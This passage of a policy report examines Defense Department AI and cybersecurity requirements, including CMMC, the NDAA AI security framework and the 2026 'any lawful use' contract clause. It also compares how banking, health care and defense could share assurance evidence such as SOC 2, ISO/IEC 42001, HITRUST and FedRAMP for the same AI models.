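- In August 2026, self-assessment scores reached a record high, but contractors doubted that their own scores were accurate (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*).
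- After the suspension, most respondents to a survey by the assessment firm Redspin either had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

CyberSheath and Redspin both sell compliance services to contractors, so their respondents probably take certification more seriously than the average supplier does.

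The department also asked companies which security controls reduced their risk most and which cost a lot for little benefit, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. The questions were sensible, but they came more than eight years after the department's deadline for meeting all 110 requirements. Davies said that compliance "doesn't equal security" and criticized CMMC for ignoring the machinery on suppliers' production lines. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

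### Defense AI policy, from principles to a statute

In February 2020, three years before NIST released the AI RMF, the department adopted five ethical principles for AI:

- responsible: people use judgment and remain answerable for the system
- equitable: the department takes steps to minimize unintended bias
- traceable: staff understand the technology, and its methods and data are open to audit
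- reliable: the system has defined uses, and the department tests it for them
- governable: people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

Most of the Defense Department's five AI ethical principles match a characteristic of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework. Privacy has no direct counterpart among the five, though privacy law still applies to the department.

The department's Chief Digital and AI Office turned the principles into practical questions in its Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023. The toolkit includes the Defense AI Guide on Risk, which draws on the AI RMF and adds categories such as operational and political risk. The toolkit and the guide are voluntary for the department's own programs.

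The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) covers only security. It matches attacks on AI systems to controls from the catalog for national security systems, which is based on SP 800-53. Although the department must assess and authorize every system, each program decides which of the guide's suggested controls are appropriate and feasible. In an interview with Federal News Network, the department's then chief information security officer called a similar, earlier set of AI controls "a little bit more vague" than usual.

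U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) went further, requiring the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and then make contractors follow it. The framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing programs, including CMMC. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

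*CMMC for AI?* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the section sets no deadline for the framework and requires only a status report to Congress by June 16, 2026. If the work took as long as CMMC did, the first contracts with AI security requirements would appear in late 2031. Seven months after the act became law, the department suspended the part of CMMC that would have provided independent checks.

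The section also treats risk narrowly. Its requirements must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. A contractor could protect a target-recognition model perfectly under this framework even if the model mistook ambulances for trucks. A different part of the same act covers accuracy. The Institute for Law & AI describes that part as requiring a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses.

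| Document | Force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles, 2020 | Department policy | Still the basis of the department's approach, according to GAO |
| Responsible AI Toolkit and risk guide, 2023 | Voluntary | Under a general order to align AI guidance with the 2026 strategy |
| AI cybersecurity guide, July 2025 | Guidance | The department's online library still listed it in July 2026 |
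| AI security framework, December 2025 | Law, once the department writes it | No deadline |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | Order from the secretary | In force |

The cybersecurity guide's status is less settled than its place in the library suggests. It adapts a process that the department began replacing two months after publishing the guide, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025).

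### A contract clause that removes limits

In the AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth ordered the AI office to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

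For cybersecurity, the department used contracts to add to its suppliers' duties, but the new clause removes limits that suppliers place on the department. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), the administration designated the AI developer Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February and barred it from federal contracts. This came after Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Other developers then made deals that appear to give the Pentagon more control.

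The department argues that elected officials and the law should govern the military, not a supplier's terms of service. A company's limits can also change whenever its management does. But the AI RMF encourages developers to define a system's suitable uses, and a developer often knows best where its model is unreliable. A model can perform badly at a legal use, so the clause may exclude technical warnings along with policy objections. A better clause would let the department set the rules on lawful use but require developers to disclose known technical limits.

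The department's power as a buyer has limits too. It can choose among many machine shops, but only a few companies make the most capable models. Toh and Mullins cite reports that the military was struggling to remove Anthropic's models from critical systems.

Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October the department gave its buyers further guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI purchases. A developer that sells one model to both a bank and the Air Force may therefore have to show separately that the model is fair to loan applicants and that it is neutral by the government's definition.

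### Where military needs depart from the AI RMF

Secrecy limits the transparency that NIST asks for, because neither the public nor an outside assessor without clearance can inspect test results for a secret weapon. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) notes that Congress exempted the department from the public inventory in which other agencies list their uses of AI. Secrecy explains the exemption for a target-recognition system but not for software that schedules office repairs.

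An enemy will paint, cover or move vehicles to fool a model that looks for them, whereas patients do not disguise their symptoms to defeat a hospital's software. A military model that scored well in a test can therefore fail as soon as the enemy learns how it works. Testers have to imitate an opponent and repeat their tests as the opponent adapts. A three-year certificate is poorly suited to this, especially if suppliers update their models every month.

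The AI RMF describes a safe system as one that does not endanger people, which does not fit weapons because they are designed to cause harm. The military instead has to determine whether a weapon can be aimed at lawful targets and whether people remain responsible for its use. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The law of armed conflict still applies after a waiver.

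A unit under drone attack may be safer with an imperfect defense now than with a well-tested one next year, whereas a bank can postpone a chatbot for six months and lose little. For this reason, the department's leaders treat slow testing as an operational risk, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

### What was tailored and what was dropped

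A change counts as tailoring if it follows from a military risk or a law, and if the department puts something in place of what it removes. Several changes pass that test:

| Subject | What the department changed | Tailored or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Uses the catalog for national security systems | Tailored |
| Safety | Reviews autonomous weapons for human judgment and lawful use | Tailored |
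| Transparency | Keeps records of AI uses inside the department | Tailored for secret systems, dropped for ordinary ones |
| Bias | Keeps the "equitable" principle, but the 2026 strategy discusses only ideological bias | Unclear |
| Testing before use | Lets a board waive requirements not set by statute | Dropped wherever the board does so |
| Developers' limits on use | Replaces them with "any lawful use" | Dropped |

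The argument from speed is strong for drone defenses and weak for office software. Yet the strategy applies to both, and one of its projects gives AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff. Rushing out an office assistant that drafts personnel reviews brings no military advantage, and its users lose the protection of careful testing.

The treatment of bias could also cause a practical problem. If a recognition model works worse on vehicles common in one region, or on people in one kind of clothing, soldiers may attack the wrong target. That is an accuracy failure, regardless of one's views on diversity policy. The 2020 principle covers it, but a program manager who has read only the strategy might not look for it.

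### What auditors have found

In January 2025 the inspector general also reported that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorizing CMMC's outside assessment firms. An authority that wants others to rely on certificates has to supervise the companies that issue them, which adds to the cost of the system.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026) found that the Chief Digital and AI Office had supported the responsible use of AI since 2022 but had problems with collaboration and staffing. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO recommended that the office define roles in its responsible AI forum and how often the forum meets. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. According to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*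 (2026), officials told the auditors that projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

The 2019 audit of contractors found a similar problem. In both cases, the department had written standards but no reliable way to check whether people followed them. It could respond by requiring contractors to undergo independent assessment as a condition of the sale. No customer can impose such a condition on the department's own AI programs, so oversight depends on Congress, auditors and the department's leaders, who have ranked speed above caution.

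### NATO and Britain

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for responsible military use of AI, and in 2024 it revised its AI strategy. The principles resemble the Pentagon's but list lawfulness separately. NATO's members buy most of their weapons themselves, so the alliance cannot write its principles into those contracts and depends on each government to apply them.

Britain, like the United States, has one main military buyer, but it has moved in the opposite direction on both AI and cybersecurity. In 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI that turned its 2022 principles into duties for its own organizations, including naming a senior officer for responsible AI. In 2025 it launched a four-level cybersecurity certification for suppliers, a year before the Pentagon suspended its outside assessments. A British company that supplies both governments now faces two sets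 of levels, and the United States, which has the larger defense budget, requires less independent proof.

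## One AI model, several sectors: who accepts whose evidence

Banking, health care and defense each want their own evidence about AI, but much of it has to come from the same few developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of others make most of the general-purpose models that American organizations buy. Only the developer knows what data it trained a model on, which of its employees can read the text customers send, and when it plans to replace the model.

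A global bank may have enough bargaining power to get answers through its contract, but a 40-bed hospital does not, and no developer could host a separate audit for each of its thousands of customers. So developers give every buyer the same standard documents.

### What developers hand over

| Document | What it contains | What it leaves out about a particular use |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's own account of a model's abilities, dangers and test results at release | Accuracy on one bank's products or one hospital's records |
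| Outside test report | Findings of testers who don't work for the developer, often on severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks | Ordinary mistakes in everyday work |
| SOC 2 report | An accountant's findings on whether security and privacy safeguards worked over a period of months | Whether the model's answers are right |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An auditor's confirmation that the company has a system for managing AI | Whether any one model performs well |
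| Documentation under the EU's code of practice | Technical facts, such as the model's intended tasks and the kinds of data behind it | How the customer's finished product behaves |

Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its standard form separates what a developer keeps for regulators from what it gives companies that build on the model. An American hospital has no right to either part, though a developer could choose to share them.

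Corporate buyers ask for the SOC 2 report more routinely than any other document, but its limits are easy to miss. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company's report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. OpenAI does not list the fifth category in the SOC 2 criteria, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The criteria may change soon. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, is taking comments on a revision until January 15, 2027.

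Buyers also have to check which products a document covers. In OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), six of eight business products, including the version for health care, fall under all three listed audits. The other two fall under only two. One of them is OpenAI Presence, a platform for customer-facing voice and chat agents, so a bank that wanted a customer-service agent would get less audit evidence than one that wanted a writing assistant.

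Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 vary even more. CEPA, a policy research institute, lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. The companies' own pages, such as Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* and Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, show that they did not all certify the same thing:

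| Company | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its consumer and business AI products and models |
| Google | Its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | The models it sells through its Azure cloud, including OpenAI's, and a security assistant |
| IBM | The management system for its Granite language models |

Microsoft and OpenAI both sell OpenAI's models. A bank that buys a model through Azure therefore relies on Microsoft's certificate, while a hospital that buys the same model directly from OpenAI relies on OpenAI's.

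### Schemes meant for every industry

Several organizations now sell or run assessments that any industry could accept.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, maintains a list of AI safeguards called the AI Controls Matrix and a public registry of companies that follow it. Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about itself. At Level 2, an outside assessor checks the safeguards, usually by extending an audit the company already has, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft and Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, were the first to reach Level 2, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). Theta Lake (2026), which sells compliance software, has since joined them.

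The alliance also offers a badge for Level 1 questionnaires that pass a check by an AI program. The program checks whether the answers are complete and clear but cannot verify that they are true, so the badge is not equivalent to an audit. OpenAI's security page states that the alliance's registry has "evaluated" its products, but the badge below that sentence is labeled "Self-Assessment". Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) contains only Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic also has a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate, so a registry entry can omit evidence that a company has.

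HITRUST, whose security framework is best known in health care, certifies the security of AI systems that are already in use. HITRUST's *Robust AI System Security Assurance* describes a program open to AI providers in every industry. An outside assessor does the testing, and HITRUST reviews the results before issuing a certificate. A company that builds on someone else's model can "inherit" safeguards, meaning it can count those the model's provider has already had tested. The certificate covers only a defined scope, according to a sample letter (HITRUST, 2025). HDAI, which makes predictive tools for health care, has earned the certificate (HDAI, 2026). HITRUST's latest annual report does not give the number of its AI certificates.

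Certifiers have also begun to recognize each other. The Cloud Security Alliance's registry shows which companies hold AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves quarterly test attacks on the agent. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC-1's owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has since joined with the accountants' body, the AICPA, on a certification for AI systems and agents.

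FedRAMP is the only one of these programs that the government runs. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its service for software developers had received authorization at the Moderate level, the middle of three. The company went through FedRAMP 20x, a faster process that relies more on automated evidence.

FedRAMP (2025) had moved ChatGPT Enterprise up its queue the previous August, under five criteria for AI services:

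- office features such as single sign-on
- protection and separation of customers' data
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
- a place on the government's purchasing schedule
- readiness to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of these concerns the accuracy of the model's answers. That is reasonable for a cloud security program, but an agency would be wrong to treat the authorization as approval of the AI itself.

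### Who formally accepts the results

Congress has given FedRAMP more legal weight than any private certificate. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, federal agencies must presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for their approval of the same service. An agency can still add requirements if it shows a need for them, and it must record its reasons if it finds the assessment seriously deficient. The presumption applies to the Department of Veterans Affairs when it buys software for its hospitals, but not to a private hospital or a bank. It ends on December 23, 2027, unless Congress renews it.

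The Defense Department has also adopted FedRAMP for its suppliers. Its 2024 certification rule requires a contractor that stores CUI in a commercial cloud service to choose one with a FedRAMP Moderate authorization or an equivalent. This is acceptance across sectors, since a civilian program's assessment satisfies a military requirement. The assessment covers only the security of the service, so the contractor still has to protect its own accounts and computers.

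By contrast, HHS's *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?* explains that the health department does not endorse or recognize private certifications under the HIPAA security rule. A hospital may pay for one, but investigators can still find a violation afterwards. The hospital could still use the records behind the certificate to show that it had recognized security practices in place for the past year.

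Bank regulators fall between the two. Their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers allows a bank to consider audit reports and independent certificates, among other things, but leaves the bank responsible for the supplier's work. An examiner can therefore accept a developer's SOC 2 report as part of the evidence and ask for more.

European law offers a clearer benefit, but not for ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate most developers have. CEPA reports that in July 2026 European standards bodies published the first standard meant to support the AI Act, on quality controls for suppliers of high-risk AI. It will carry the Act's presumption of compliance once the European Commission recognizes it. The standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but is not interchangeable with it, so CEPA expects companies to adopt both and small suppliers to struggle with the cost.

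### Twelve requests, sorted

Suppose a bank uses a model in its customer-service agent, a hospital uses the same model to summarize patients' records, and a military contractor uses it to sort maintenance reports. How many of the authorities' requests could one set of evidence satisfy if every authority were willing to accept it? The requests below are invented, and the sorting is illustrative. An authority with a different mandate could reasonably sort several of them differently.

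| Sector | Request | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Does the developer keep our data separate from other customers' data? | One document |
| Bank | What kinds of data did the developer train the model on? | One document |
| Bank | How often does the model misstate the terms of a loan? | Sector test |
| Bank | Do our staff catch a mistaken payment in time to reverse it? | Test at the site |
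| Hospital | Which of the developer's employees can read patients' records? | One document |
| Hospital | How often does a summary leave out a drug allergy? | Sector test |
| Hospital | Does it work as well on our own patients and record formats? | Test at the site |
| Hospital | Do our nurses check a summary before acting on it? | Test at the site |
| Contractor | Can anyone outside the United States reach our files? | One document |
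| Contractor | How much notice will we get before the model changes? | One document |
| Contractor | Does the model read military part numbers correctly? | Sector test |
| Contractor | Can an employee use it to open files they may not see? | Test at the site |

Five requests need only one document from the developer, three need a test that a whole sector could share, and four need a test on the buyer's premises. The hospital and the contractor both ask who can see their files, but the hospital wants to know those people's job roles, while the contractor wants to know their location and nationality. A developer could satisfy both with a single page if it knew in advance which details to include.

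The effort is distributed quite differently from the number of requests. Suppose there are 100 buyers in each sector, and that it takes two hours to answer a request with a document and 20 hours to run a test:

| | Every buyer asks separately | Buyers share what they can |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 hours | 10 hours |
| Sector tests | 6,000 hours | 60 hours |
| Tests at the site | 8,000 hours | 8,000 hours |
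| Total | 15,000 hours | 8,070 hours |

Sharing saves almost half the work, and about 86% of the saving comes from the sector tests. A good shared test would take far more than 20 hours to design, but even at 500 hours each, the three tests would save 4,500 hours. Today's schemes mostly cover the documents, where there is least to save. To get the larger saving, a group of hospitals would have to agree on a set of test records and on how many missed allergies are too many, but nobody would have to invent a new certificate.

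Each new version of the model makes it harder for sectors to rely on each other's evidence. The developer can reissue a document about data storage unchanged, but the results of a test for missed allergies may not hold for the next version. OpenAI adds features to its authorized government service by notifying FedRAMP of significant changes. Sectors would need a similar notice to know when to repeat their tests.

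### The case for accepting someone else's assessment

Before the government created FedRAMP, agencies vetted the same cloud services separately and sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. A single assessment removes the repeated vetting.

Accepting evidence prepared for another sector helps the weakest buyers most. A small hospital that can rely on a report written for a large bank's security staff gets a more thorough examination of the model than it could have demanded or paid for. Developers also benefit, because their engineers can spend their time on one thorough assessment instead of hundreds of hurried ones.

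HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) has the most specific figures on the saving. In the previous year, 69.7% of assessments reused safeguards that had already been tested, and assessors spent 11.5% fewer hours on those than on the rest. The saving was 34.8% on one of HITRUST's mid-level assessments and 19.4% on the most demanding one. The overall figure is probably lower than both because companies reuse safeguards more often in long assessments, which raises that group's average hours. HITRUST is reporting on its own product, and companies that reuse safeguards may be simpler to assess for other reasons. The figures also cover security in general, so they don't show what reuse would save on AI.

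### One assessor's error in every sector

The main objection is that if three sectors rely on one assessment, they also share its mistakes. Suppose that a model service has a serious flaw and that any competent assessor has a 10% chance of missing it:

| | Three separate assessments | One shared assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three sectors miss the flaw | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one sector misses it | 27% | 10% |
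| Average number of sectors that miss it | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On average, the same number of sectors miss the flaw whether they share one assessment or each do their own. Separate assessments make it very unlikely that all the sectors are exposed at once, but only if the assessors work independently. Sectors that miss the flaw are protected only if whoever finds it tells them. Regulators who keep their findings confidential pay for three assessments and lose much of the benefit.

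Microsoft's GCC High, a set of cloud services for sensitive government data, shows how independence can fail even with several reviewers. ProPublica reported that an outside firm and the Justice Department had both examined the product by early 2020, when the department adopted it. FedRAMP's own reviewers then spent nearly five years asking for diagrams of how Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers, and never got the detail they wanted, even for email. Agencies and defense companies could use the product in the meantime. In late 2024, FedRAMP authorized it with a warning to buyers. It did so largely because agencies across the government were already using the product.

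All the reviewers depended on what Microsoft gave them. Microsoft also chose and paid the outside firms, as FedRAMP's rules allow. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two of these firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had admitted privately that they couldn't get the information they needed. Kratos stands by its official assessment. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and blames the dispute on the lack of any standard for such diagrams. That defense matters for AI, which has even fewer agreed standards for what a developer has to show.

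A shared certificate can also be false. In 2026, anonymous former customers accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating audit evidence for hundreds of companies. Corporate Compliance Insights reports their claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that it supplied only standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the final reports. IANS Research warns that if the reports were flawed, the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on them. A bank therefore has a reason to read a supplier's report closely, even if its examiner accepts the report.

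Some repetition is useful, but it need not mean one assessment per sector. If two independent firms each examined the service and all three sectors saw both reports, the chance of missing the flaw would fall to 1%, with a third less work than three separate assessments. A central reviewer can also catch careless work. HITRUST sent 14.2% of submissions back to the assessors in 2025 because of possible quality problems. Neither safeguard would have been enough for GCC High, because a second firm or a central reviewer would have been equally unable to assess it from the same incomplete diagrams. The authorities that rely on a shared assessment would also need to agree to withhold approval when an answer is missing, and to do so even when the product is already popular.
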